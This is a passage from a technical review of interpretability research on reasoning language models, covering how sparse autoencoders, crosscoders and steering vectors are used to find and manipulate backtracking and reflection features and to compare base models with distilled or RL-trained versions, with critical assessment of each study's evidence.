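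Sparse autoencoders learn features without labels, so researchers have to find the ones for reasoning behaviors among thousands of others. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reports features for backtracking and similar behaviors in sparse autoencoders trained on the full R1. Researchers often search for such features using words like "wait", which can reintroduce the labels that training didn't need.

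### Ranking features with ReasonScore

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 of the distilled Llama 8B. Half of the billion training tokens came from chat data and half from reasoning data that included R1's traces. To find features related to reasoning, they first looked for words that R1 uses much more often than the reference solutions to the same problems. They chose ten that express uncertainty, reflection or exploration, and scored each feature i by its activity around those words:

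ReasonScoreᵢ = nearᵢ × Hᵢ^0.7 − elsewhereᵢ

Here nearᵢ is the feature's share of all feature activity in a window from two tokens before each word to three after, and elsewhereᵢ is its share in the rest of the text. Hᵢ measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, from 0 for a single word to 1 for all ten equally. Suppose a feature has 1% of the activity near the words and 0.2% elsewhere. It scores 0.8% if it responds equally to all ten words, 0.23% if it responds equally to two of them, and −0.2% if it responds to only one. The score therefore filters out a feature that detects only "wait", but not one that detects hesitant words in general.

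Galichin and colleagues inspected the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then steered with single features, adding each feature's direction at twice its maximum activation. The table gives accuracy by majority vote over four responses, with average reasoning tokens in brackets:

| Feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
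|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.3% (12,400) | 93.2% (3,900) | 50.0% (7,900) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12,000) | 95.0% (3,600) | 53.0% (7,500) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14,100) | 94.0% (4,700) | 51.0% (9,000) |
| 4395 | 56.7% (14,700) | 95.4% (4,100) | 52.0% (8,500) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11,100) | 93.0% (3,400) | 46.5% (6,700) |

Galichin and colleagues conclude that amplifying certain features lengthens reasoning and is associated with higher accuracy. But amplifying feature 61104 produced the largest accuracy gain while slightly shortening the traces, and amplifying feature 16778 lengthened them by 14% to 21% with a much smaller gain.

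The accuracy gains are also uncertain. The 13.4-point gain on AIME is four problems out of 30. Galichin and colleagues tried all 46 features on MATH-500 and tested ten of them further. They chose nine of those ten because they scored best on MATH-500, so chance probably inflated the MATH-500 results. Of the 46, only nine raised accuracy by at least half a point, and eight lowered it by up to four points. Steering at the same strength with features unrelated to reasoning would show how much scores vary anyway.

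### Dictionaries shared by two models

An ordinary SAE reconstructs the activations of one model, while a crosscoder reconstructs those of two models on the same text. The crosscoder uses one set of feature strengths for both models but gives each feature a separate direction vector in each. If a feature's vector is much longer in the distilled model than in the base model, the feature matters mainly for reconstructing the distilled model's activations.

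Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, trained crosscoders with 32,768 features on Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and their distilled versions. They measured how specific each feature is to the distilled model:

NRN = distilled size / (base size + distilled size)

A feature's NRN is its size in the distilled model divided by the sum of its sizes in the distilled and base models, so a feature of size 3 in the distilled model and 1 in the base model has an NRN of 0.75. Most features had an NRN close to 0.5, meaning that the two models share them. The features most specific to the distilled models included one for noticing a possible mistake and one for checking a computation.

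Baek and Tegmark then removed features that were often active at words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "But". This made the distilled model much less likely to write those words and hardly affected the base model. But they removed only features with an NRN above 0.5, which by definition have larger directions in the distilled model. Removing them therefore changes that model more, so some of the difference comes from how they chose the features.

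In one example each, steering with one feature made a distilled model think at great length about "What is 5-1?", and steering with another produced short, direct reasoning about a number sequence. Some features specific to the base model also responded to reasoning text, but Baek and Tegmark suspect that these only track the word "wait", partly because steering with them didn't make the base model correct itself more.

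Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, searched for features that affect whether the distilled Llama 8B writes "wait" next. Their crosscoder covers layer 15 of this model and its base model. They used attribution patching to estimate each feature's contribution from its strength fⱼ, its direction vⱼ and the gradient of M, the total probability of "wait" in its various spellings:

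contribution ≈ fⱼ × vⱼᵀ∇M

For example, if a feature has strength 2 and vⱼᵀ∇M is 0.03, removing the feature should lower the probability of "wait" by about six percentage points. Troitskii and colleagues averaged these estimates over 620 traces that they cut off just before the first "wait", and studied the 50 features that most promoted the word and the 50 that most suppressed it.

Many of the features that promote "wait" seem to represent little more than the word itself. They were most active on "wait" and "But", and adding them often made the model write "WaitWait" over and over. The suppressing features had more varied effects. Depending on the feature, the model returned to its first approach, kept repeating that it didn't know, or drifted to unrelated topics. More of the suppressing features were also specific to the distilled model, though Troitskii and colleagues warn that crosscoders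 sort features imperfectly. Reasoning training may therefore change both when a model writes "wait" and what it does instead.

Most of this steering evidence comes from one question about prime numbers, with edits whose norms were up to 1.5 times that of the activation. Edits that large can make a model's text incoherent, which may explain some of the repetition and drift. Troitskii and colleagues steered only the first 100 tokens of responses to 100 MATH-500 problems, because steering whole responses lowered their quality. Three suppressing features lengthened responses by 21% to 39% and gave accuracies of 79%, 81% and 84%, compared with 81% without steering. A promoting feature lengthened them by 45%, and accuracy fell to 61%. None of the four results is good evidence that the extra reasoning improved accuracy.

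### Features for whole steps

A single token may be too small a unit for a behavior that takes a sentence or more. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced RISE, which trains a much smaller SAE, with 2,048 features, on one activation per reasoning step. They took the distilled Qwen 1.5B's traces on 500 MATH problems, split them into steps at line breaks, and used the activation at each break.

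Training needed no labels, but finding the reflection features did. GPT-5 labeled each step as reflection, backtracking or other, and Zhang and colleagues looked up the most active features for each label. They dropped features that were active for several behaviors and averaged the remaining reflection features into one vector w. At the end of each step, they changed the part of the activation along w:

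h′ = h + αwwᵀh

| α | Effect on the component along w | Reflection steps per AIME 2025 response |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | Reversed, at half its size | 58.6 |
| −1 | Removed | 73.6 |
| 0 | Unchanged | 90.5 |
| 1 | Doubled | 131.0 |
| 1.5 | Multiplied by 2.5 | 166.9 |

Reflection changed steadily with the strength of the edit, and the same vectors worked on science and logic questions. On GPQA-Diamond, responses averaged 53.2 reflection steps without steering, 62.8 with the reflection vector strengthened and 45.4 with it weakened. But removing the component along this vector entirely left 81% of the reflection steps on AIME 2025, so most reflection doesn't depend on it.

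The edit may also work much like a word penalty. Zhang and colleagues applied it at the model's final layer, with no later layers to process the result, so it can directly change only the next token. At the end of a step, that token usually begins the next step. A vector that makes "Wait" less likely there would reduce reflection without changing how the model evaluates its work.

Confidence is hard to label, so Zhang and colleagues searched for features that make the next token more predictable when added. They called the result a confidence vector. On AIME 2025, steering with it reduced reflection from 90.5 steps to 33.8 and backtracking from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem. Numbers largely replaced words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" at the start of steps, which shows greater certainty about the next token but not necessarily about the answer.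 Combining three such vectors, with weights chosen for each question, raised accuracy by up to 4.7 points and cut token use by 13.7%.

### Thinking and non-thinking modes

In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to compare two ways of running the distilled Qwen 7B on mathematics problems. In thinking mode the model wrote its usual trace, and in non-thinking mode the researchers kept the trace empty so that the model went straight to a solution. They trained a separate SAE for each mode at layer 13 and studied the features with the highest total activation.

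In thinking mode, one feature dominated at every level of difficulty, accounting for 82 of the 100 strongest activations on easy problems and all 100 on hard ones. It tended to activate during trial calculations and near phrases such as "let's see". In non-thinking mode, the strongest feature responded to mathematical formatting and accounted for 37 of the 100 strongest activations on easy problems and all 100 on hard ones.

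Cheng and colleagues conclude that thinking mode relies on a few strongly active features, while non-thinking mode spreads its activity across more features and adapts to difficulty. This conclusion is weakened by their use of a separate SAE for each mode. The two SAEs were trained on different text, with different batch sizes and numbers of passes through the data, and each has its own scale for feature strengths, so some of the contrast may come from the SAEs. One SAE trained on both modes would allow a direct comparison.

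The researchers also suppressed each of the three most active thinking features while the model wrote its trace:

| Suppressed feature | Change in length | Markers such as "wait", per 1,000 tokens | Answers still in the required box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28634 | +454% | +34.2 | 0% |
| 4416 | +410% | −19.4 | 10% |
| 8893 | +107% | −4.3 | 0% |

Cheng and colleagues interpret the longer output as compensation for disrupted reasoning, but general damage is a simpler explanation. Removing any of the most active features changes the activation substantially, and all three removals led to long, repetitive text without properly formatted answers. To show that these features have a special role in reasoning, the researchers would have to compare these results with the effects of removing similarly strong features unrelated to reasoning.

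### Testing whether features respond to reasoning or to words

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that the sparsity penalty itself favors features for characteristic words. They model a reasoning activation as one fixed direction for a recurring word plus a part that varies with content and phrasing and is spread over many other directions. In this model, the penalty shrinks every component by a fixed amount and sets anything smaller than that amount to zero. Suppose the word's component is 1 and there are 100 other components of about 0.1 each, which together are as long as the word's component. If the penalty subtracts 0.3, the word's component falls to 0.7 and nearly all the others become zero.

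This shows how an SAE could learn the word and miss the reasoning, but it relies on a model in which reasoning passages share only the word. If backtracking passages also share a direction that doesn't depend on wording, the SAE could keep that too. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments.

The researchers started with features that were more active on reasoning traces than on web text and took the 100 with the largest standardized difference for each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset. They count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it also stays inactive on ordinary text that merely contains typical reasoning phrases, and stays active on paraphrases that preserve the reasoning.

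For the first test, they found the words and short phrases that activated each feature most and inserted a few into ordinary text. They tried several ways of inserting them and counted the one with the strongest effect. An increase of at least 0.8 standard deviations counted as large, 0.5 as medium and 0.2 as small. These are some of the results, in percent of features:

| Model and reasoning text | Large | Medium | Small | Negligible |
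|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama 8B, mathematics | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| Distilled Llama 8B, general questions | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Gemma 3 12B (layer 22), mathematics | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Gemma 3 4B (layer 27), mathematics | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Gemma 2 9B, general questions | 6 | 4 | 33 | 57 |

In the main tests, on Gemma 3 and the distilled Llama, 45% to 90% of features responded at least slightly to the inserted words. Large effects are better evidence, because counting only the strongest of several attempts makes small effects easier to find. Between 23% and 66% of features showed a large effect in those tests, compared with no more than 8% in the two Gemma 2 models. Features' dependence on words therefore varies a lot between models and their SAEs.

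The second test covered features that had passed the first. Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each feature detects, then tried to show that the feature doesn't detect reasoning. It wrote ordinary text meant to activate the feature, and it paraphrased the reasoning examples that activated the feature most strongly so that they no longer would. Ordinary text counted against a feature if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on the reasoning examples, and a paraphrase counted if it produced less than 5% of that activation. The test ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once Gemini had three successes of each kind.

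None of the 248 features in the main tests qualified as genuine reasoning features. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". This is strong evidence against any of them being a pure reasoning detector, but the standard is very strict. A feature that tracked backtracking correctly in 95% of cases could still fail, because Gemini was searching for exceptions. It would help to know how often features with an uncontroversial meaning, such as a topic or a programming language, pass the same test.

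Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, with each of its three top-ranked features. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with it. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Two of the GPQA-Diamond scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so steering probably stopped the model from giving usable answers on many questions, although the abstract describes the changes as minimal. The drops don't show that the features represent reasoning.

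Steering that works as intended is also ambiguous evidence that a feature represents reasoning. Ma and colleagues point out that a feature for the word "wait" can make the model write "wait", and the model already tends to re-check its work after writing that word. Steering can therefore change the model's reasoning even if the feature represents only the word.

### Dictionaries for longer passages

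The most direct reply is to train the SAE on longer stretches of text. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations of Qwen3.5-9B-Base over passages of 32 to 512 tokens and trained an SAE, called Mean-Chunk, to reconstruct the averages. For comparison, they trained two token-level SAEs on the same text. From each SAE they chose one feature for each of five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, then tested the features on rewritten passages.

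When passages were rewritten to keep the backtracking but remove cue words such as "wait", the Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66% of them, while both token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5%. This supports the concern that token-level features track cue words rather than backtracking itself, but also shows that a dictionary can represent backtracking without those words.

Wang and colleagues also removed the reasoning but kept the cue words, to check that the features did not activate. They averaged the results of both tests into one score, where a feature that never activates would get 50%. Across all five kinds of reasoning, the token-level SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%. Three versions that also learned to predict a neighboring passage scored 59% to 64%, a clear improvement but far from reliable.

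The passages came from ordinary text, and the model had no reasoning training. A feature that activates on a story about hikers turning back at a blocked path may be unrelated to whether a reasoning model abandons its own approach. Wang and colleagues also found that Mean-Chunk features steered general text best, but they did not test steering on reasoning traces.

### Which earlier findings the challenge reaches

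Ma and colleagues tested only one of the dictionaries behind the earlier findings, and they chose features from it in a different way:

| Study | What the dictionary describes | How researchers chose features | Tested by Ma and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galichin and colleagues | Single tokens | Activity near ten words | Same dictionary, different selection |
| Baek and Tegmark | Single tokens in two models | Larger direction in the distilled model | No |
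| Troitskii and colleagues | Single tokens in two models | Effect on the probability of "wait" | No |
| Zhang and colleagues (RISE) | Line breaks between steps | GPT-5 labels or next-token predictability | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | Single tokens, one dictionary per mode | Highest total activation | No |

The challenge applies most directly to the work of Galichin and colleagues, because Ma and colleagues used that group's SAE for their tests on the distilled Llama model. In those tests, 59% to 77% of the selected features responded to inserted words. Ma and colleagues ranked features by the contrast with web text instead of by ReasonScore, so the 46 features Galichin and colleagues identified may not be among those that failed. But those 46 need the same tests, because ReasonScore selects features that are active near particular words.

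The other studies used different dictionaries, so the failure rates don't apply to them, but their features may also follow particular words rather than reasoning behaviors. Troitskii and colleagues chose features by their effect on "wait", and Cheng and colleagues measured metacognition by counting words such as "wait" and "maybe". In RISE, GPT-5's labels agreed with keyword matching on more than 85% of steps, so the labels alone aren't enough to tell whether a feature follows the behavior or its usual wording.

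Ma and colleagues also place Venhoff and colleagues' steering vectors in this line of work. Those vectors are differences of means, so the argument about sparsity doesn't apply to them, but they could still partly represent characteristic words.

The challenge also doesn't settle whether reasoning is spread over many features that each fail the test alone, or whether some features respond to both a word and the behavior. Researchers could test the latter by adding a feature while blocking its associated words, then counting how often the model still changes its method or corrects an error.

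## Comparisons of base models with their reasoning-trained versions

Finding a backtracking feature in a reasoning model doesn't show whether training built the whole mechanism or connected parts the base model already had. Two studies address this question by using one model to help steer the other. The first takes a direction from a base model and uses it to steer the distilled version. The second steers a base model at moments determined by its reasoning-trained version, then measures how much this reduces the accuracy difference between them.

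### A backtracking direction taken from the base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with the distilled Llama 8B in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (July 2025). The distilled model answered 300 prompts, and GPT-4o labeled the backtracking sentences in its traces. The researchers then ran both models over the same traces and computed a difference of means for each at layer 10.

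Venhoff and colleagues computed the original backtracking vector from activations on the backtracking passage and the token just before it. Ward and colleagues used activations from 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking sentence, a window that usually includes the start of the previous sentence. Vectors from this window steered better than vectors from the backtracking sentence. Activations don't depend on later tokens, so those in this window can't simply be a response to the "Wait" that follows.

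To measure backtracking, the researchers counted how often the steered model wrote "wait" or "hmm":

| Source of the vector | Added to the distilled model | Added to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Much more backtracking | No backtracking |
| Distilled model | Much more backtracking | No backtracking |

The two vectors worked about equally well. Their cosine similarity was about 0.74, which is high, but some similarity is expected. Both vectors come from the same text, and distillation started from the base model's weights, so any feature of the text that both models represent would give similar vectors. The steering result is stronger evidence, because a vector computed only from the base model's activations still makes the distilled model backtrack.

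Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents some concept that precedes backtracking, but only the distilled model has learned to backtrack in response to it. As a toy example, suppose both models compute a signal s and add ws to the score for "Wait". If w is 0 in the base model and 2 in the distilled model, raising s by 3 raises the distilled model's score by 6 and leaves the base model's unchanged.

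The base model produced its activations as it processed traces generated by the distilled model, which already contained plenty of backtracking. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the direction is active when the base model generates its own text. Its result is consistent with *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), which found that steering vectors trained in one model often kept part of their effect in a closely related one.

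### What the direction represents

A vector could produce backtracking in a trivial way, by directly raising the score of "Wait". The logit lens tests for this. It multiplies the vector by the model's output matrix W, as if the vector were already at the last layer, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Ward and colleagues averaged the scores of the tokens containing "wait" or "but":

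s(v) = mean of (Wv) over those tokens

For the base-derived vector at layer 10, this average was not significantly positive. Vectors from later layers scored high on these words but steered less well. The layer-10 vector must therefore work through later layers, which turn it into a higher probability of "Wait", and the logit lens can't show what those layers respond to.

The direction that Ward and colleagues found may represent confidence, because the confidence direction that Cheng and colleagues tested in other models also changes backtracking without corresponding to words like "Wait". Ward and colleagues investigated whether their direction represents something like uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive.

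They also compared the vector with five other ways of changing the activations: adding the overall mean activation, adding random noise, amplifying each activation, and adding vectors for deduction or for setting up the problem. The backtracking vector increased "Wait" far more than any of these, though random noise also had some effect. The text stayed coherent and the model seemed to backtrack more, but the researchers based this only on reading examples.

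Noise may cause small mistakes that the model then detects, or it may weaken whatever normally keeps the model on its current line of reasoning. In either case, part of a steering vector's effect on backtracking could come from general disturbance. Many of the steering studies described earlier did not include a control with noise of matching magnitude, so they can't rule this out.

The direction did poorly as a probe for backtracking. It was active across much of the text, including places where no backtracking followed, and was sometimes absent when the model did backtrack. Probes usually have the opposite problem, in that they can predict a behavior without influencing it. Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking, partly because steering worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones.

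Counting keywords also exaggerates the effect somewhat. Without steering, GPT-4o classified 63% of the sentences containing "wait" as backtracking, compared with 48% at the strongest setting tested. The share of GPT-4o's backtracking sentences that contained the keyword changed much less, from 65% to 63%. If strong steering made "wait" sentences ten times as common, backtracking as classified by GPT-4o would still have become about eight times as common. The bigger limitation is that the study covers only one pair of models, and its reasoning model is distilled, not RL-trained.

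### Building a hybrid from two models

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) use a method they call constructive model diffing. Model diffing means finding out what fine-tuning changed in a model. The constructive version tries to rebuild the change from a few understandable parts and checks how well the rebuilt model performs. In this paper, the parts are a set of reasoning behaviors and a rule for when to use each one.

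To find the behaviors, the researchers collected about 430,000 sentences from each reasoning model's traces and averaged the activations over each sentence. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these averages, with at most three features active per sentence. The dictionaries they chose have only 5 to 15 features, and each feature serves as a category. A language model read example sentences and gave the categories names such as "Problem Restatement", "Arithmetic Computation", "Answer Declarations" and "Metacognitive Self-Prompts".

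The category names are reasonably reliable. When a person named 15 categories without seeing the model's labels, eight of the names fully matched the labels and six partly matched. The researchers also retrained one dictionary with five random seeds, and 93% of the features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.7. But they report elsewhere that features within a dictionary tend to have cosine similarities near 1. If that was true of this dictionary, most features would match most others, and the seed test would be little evidence that the categories are stable.

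The next step is to train one steering vector per category in the base model:

1. The reasoning model writes solutions, and the base model reads them.
2. The researchers find the tokens where the base model's top prediction differs from what the reasoning model wrote.
3. They label each of these positions with the category most active in the reasoning model.
4. They train the category's vector V, along with a small network that sets its strength α, to make the base model predict the reasoning model's token.

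At a position with category c, the steered activation is:

h′ = h + α(h, c)V_c

Unlike a difference of means, these vectors are optimized to change the output, so they can have effects that no naturally occurring direction has.

The finished hybrid runs both models side by side. If they predict the same next token, the hybrid outputs it. Otherwise, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, and the base model generates the next token with that category's vector added.

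In one example, Qwen2.5-32B had to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| for a quadratic ax² + bx + c that stays between −1 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1. The base model alone got it wrong. The hybrid first arrived at 1, wrote that "this seems to be an underestimation", then tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1 and reached the right answer, 17. The researchers present this as self-checking induced by steering. However, these were the first values the hybrid tried after doubting its answer, and it chose them without deriving them. The base model may have remembered this well-known polynomial, or the reasoning model's signals may have helped steer it there.

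### How much of the gap the hybrids recover

The measure of success is the gap recovered:

gap recovered = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning model accuracy − base accuracy)

In an earlier version of the paper, from October 2025, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 63.4% on MATH-500, the hybrid 84.4% and QwQ-32B 86.4%. The hybrid recovered 21.0 of the 23.0 points between the base model and QwQ-32B, or 91% of the gap.

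The 2026 version covers nine pairs and three benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH-500 and 1,000 other MATH problems. The RL-trained models come from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a family made by applying RL directly to Qwen2.5 base models. QwQ-32B now counts as mixed because its training combined imitation of reasoning examples with RL.

| Reasoning model | Training | Tokens steered on MATH-500 | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
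| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 0.5B to 32B | RL | 5% to 12% | 76% on average |
| QwQ-32B | Mixed | 23% | About 20% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B and 32B | Distillation | 13% and 23% | About 15% to 20% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B and Llama 8B | Distillation | 12% and 13% | About zero |

Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11% for the distilled models, though the individual results average about 8.5%. Either figure is far below 76%. The researchers conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use behaviors the base model already has, whereas distillation teaches it new ones.

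The comparison is cleanest at 32 billion parameters, because all three reasoning models come from the same base model. Open-Reasoner-Zero recovers by far the most at that size. The 1.5 billion comparison is less clean because the distilled model started from Qwen2.5-Math and the RL-trained model started from ordinary Qwen2.5.

The gap between the base and reasoning models may reflect more than reasoning ability. The base model and the hybrid received a bare question-and-answer prompt, while the reasoning models were also told to reason step by step and to box the answer. RL also teaches a model to finish with an answer in the expected form. For the smallest Open-Reasoner-Zero model, "Answer Declarations" accounted for 28% of the steered positions on MATH-500 and 32% on GSM8K, so steering could have recovered some of the gap by getting the base model to state its answer properly. For the 32B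 model, the most common category on MATH-500 was performing calculations, at 37%. Neither category is the re-checking that most steering studies try to control.

### How the claim changed after October 2025

The October version had five pairs and no Open-Reasoner-Zero models. Its results for the larger distilled models were much higher:

| Reasoning model | October 2025, MATH-500 | 2026, three benchmarks |
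|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 17.7% | About zero |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 3.5% | About zero |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 58.2% | About 15% to 20% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 57.1% | About 15% to 20% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | About 20% |

In October, Venhoff and colleagues suggested that distillation might also mainly teach smaller models when to use different reasoning strategies. By 2026 they had concluded the opposite about distillation. They kept the claim about RL, but on entirely different evidence. They had originally relied on QwQ-32B, which they then described as RL-trained. They now rely on Open-Reasoner-Zero, since QwQ-32B recovers about as little as the distilled model of the same size.

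The drop most likely comes from a change in the reasoning model's role. The October hybrid tried several steering strengths for each steered token and kept whichever resulting token the reasoning model rated most probable. Suppose three strengths led the base model to write 12, 15 and 18. The reasoning model would then choose the number itself, not only when to calculate. The 2026 hybrid drops this step and uses the small trained network to set the strength. The prompts and the training of the vectors also changed, so the size of each change's effect is unknown.

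The October version also includes ablations with QwQ-32B on MATH-500. That hybrid had a general "bias" vector in addition to the category vectors:

| Version | Accuracy | Gap recovered (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% | 0% |
| Bias vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| Bias vector and random vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
| Bias vector and randomly chosen categories | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |

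The researchers conclude that both the specific vectors and their timing matter. The last step of about seven points is probably too large to be noise on 500 problems. But the bias vector alone accounts for 13.4 of the 21 points gained, and it doesn't involve choosing the right behavior at the right moment. The random-category test also changes which vector the hybrid applies, and none of the tests moves the steering to random positions. The tests are therefore stronger evidence for matching the vector to the situation than for timing itself.

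Work on trained vectors also suggests that the timing of steering may not be essential. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports that earlier research found trained steering vectors can match fully fine-tuned models. These vectors don't need a second model to control when they are applied.

### Testing the "when, not how" reading

If RL teaches only when to use each behavior, a hybrid should need only timing from the reasoning model. But the hybrid runs the reasoning model on the whole text at every token, and where the two models disagree can reveal part of the solution. Suppose the base model is about to write "7 × 8 = 54" and the reasoning model would write 56. The disagreement activates a calculation vector just before the mistake. If that vector only weakens the base model's first choice, the second choice may well be right. The hybrid would then appear to have learned when to calculate,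 even though the reasoning model had caught an error.

Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few vectors can't simply supply the answers. In October they wrote that 15 vectors contain too little information to produce suitable text for hundreds of different problems. That is true of the vectors, but the reasoning model also sends a new signal at each token. In a 500-token solution with 12% of tokens steered, the choice of positions and categories could convey up to about 500 bits, while a three-digit answer takes about 10. The vectors can probably use only a fraction of that capacity, but their small number doesn't by itself show that steering isn't supplying the answers.

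A simple control would block the base model's first choice at each disagreement without adding a vector. If that recovered nearly as much accuracy, the vectors would account for little of the gain. Another control would train a classifier on the base model's own activations to decide when each vector applies, so that the reasoning model isn't needed during generation.

The small share of steered tokens doesn't show that the reasoning model contributes little either. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, replaced individual tokens instead of steering. They let Qwen2.5-32B write solutions to AIME 2024 and inserted an RL-trained version's token wherever the two models' next-token probabilities differed by more than a threshold. They also did the reverse, inserting base-model tokens into the RL-trained model's text. The table shows results for two RL methods, with 32 responses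 per problem:

| RL method | Direction of the swap | Tokens replaced | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | RL tokens into base text | 3.9% | 8.2% → above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base tokens into RL text | 5.0% | 25.5% → below 8.3% |
| DAPO | RL tokens into base text | 7.8% | 8.2% → above 44% |
| DAPO | Base tokens into RL text | 10.1% | 44.8% → below 8.5% |

Replacing 4% to 10% of tokens was enough to create or erase nearly all the benefit of RL, so a hybrid that intervenes at 5% to 12% of tokens can affect nearly every decision that matters.

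The same experiments support a weaker version of the claim. At the positions where the models differed most, the RL-trained model's top token was usually among the base model's top three. RL seems mostly to shift probability among continuations that the base model already ranks highly. This is consistent with learning when to use existing behaviors, but also with learning to make better choices within each step.

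### Why distilled models may recover less

Low recovery has two possible explanations. The base model may lack the behaviors that a distilled model uses, or the training may have failed to find good vectors for them. Venhoff and colleagues report that vectors for distilled models ended training with a much higher prediction error, and they take this as evidence for the first explanation. But failing to find good vectors would also produce a high error. In October, the researchers suggested that the poor results for smaller models might be due to less clean steering directions.

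The method is more likely to produce weak vectors for distilled models. The vectors are trained to reproduce the reasoning model's exact next token, and distilled models imitate R1's conversational style, so many of their differences from the base models may be in wording. For the distilled Qwen 14B, 82% of the steered positions on MATH-500 fell under "Problem Restatement". The training traces also stopped at 2,048 tokens. Distilled models often write several thousand tokens for one MATH problem, so the vectors may have had little training on the re-checking that comes late in a trace.

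Independent evidence suggests that distillation changes a model more broadly than RL does. Meng and colleagues found that next-token probabilities barely changed at more than 83% of positions after DAPO and more than 98% after SimpleRL, while supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* summarizes an analysis in which fine-tuning and distillation activated many new attention heads for reasoning, while RL activated far fewer. In *ReJump* (2025), which compares the structure of reasoning traces, distilled models usually resembled their teachers more than their base models.

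These results make the contrast between RL and distillation credible, but they don't show that distillation adds new mechanisms. A model can change its wording at many positions and still rely on representations it already had. A larger change is also harder to reproduce with 5 to 15 vectors, whether or not it involves new mechanisms.

### The Llama 8B pair in both studies

Both studies include Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, but their results appear to disagree. Ward and colleagues found a direction in the base model that makes the distilled model backtrack, and concluded that reasoning training reuses what is already in the base model. In the 2026 hybrid tests, steering the base model brought little or no improvement, recovering −3.4%, 1.2% and −5.5% of the gap on the three benchmarks.

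The two experiments intervene on different models. Ward's result depends on the distilled model's later layers, which convert the signal into backtracking. The hybrid uses the base model's later layers, and Ward's test showed that adding the direction to the base model does not produce backtracking. In the toy version, the base model has the signal s but its weight w is zero, so no amount of steering along s will produce "Wait". Distillation could have connected a representation the base model already had to a new mechanism that uses it, which would be consistent with both sets of results.

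The hybrid is also a weak test of backtracking in this pair. On MATH-500, the most common categories were restating the question (23% of steered positions), calculation steps (19%) and arithmetic (18%). The average steering strength was 0.26, compared with 0.7 to 10 for the other eight pairs. The vectors may differ in length, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that steering this base model gave little benefit during training.

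Raising the base model's accuracy is also much harder than making it backtrack. In October, the base Llama scored 27.8% on MATH-500 and the distilled version scored 79.8%. Much of that 52-point gap may be mathematical skill learned from 800,000 examples, and making the base model reconsider its answers wouldn't give it that skill.

Neither study ran Ward's experiment on an RL-trained pair, where the two explanations predict different results. If RL mainly teaches a model when to backtrack, adding a backtracking direction from Qwen2.5-32B should be enough to make that base model backtrack. If the direction works only in Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, RL must also have built some of the connection between the direction and backtracking.

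## What changes inside a model during reasoning training

A base model and its finished reasoning version differ in billions of weights, so it is hard to tell which differences matter. To narrow them down, researchers can freeze nearly the whole model and train only a small addition, or compare activations across checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Results from both approaches suggest that reasoning training mostly changes how a model uses what it already has, but researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning also creates new features.

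### Training only the steering vectors

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) introduced steering vectors trained by RL. Each layer has one vector, which starts at zero, and the model adds it to the residual stream at every token. RL adjusts only these vectors and leaves the original weights frozen. Unlike the difference-of-means method, this method doesn't require labeled traces or choosing a behavior to target.

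In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Viacheslav Sinii and colleagues compared this method with ordinary RL on two models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vectors contain about 100,000 numbers, while the model has more than 7 billion weights. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, sampled at temperature 1 except where noted:

| What RL trained | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
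|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Nothing (greedy decoding) | 24.8% | 21.5% |
| One vector per layer | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| All weights | 43.8% | 26.4% |

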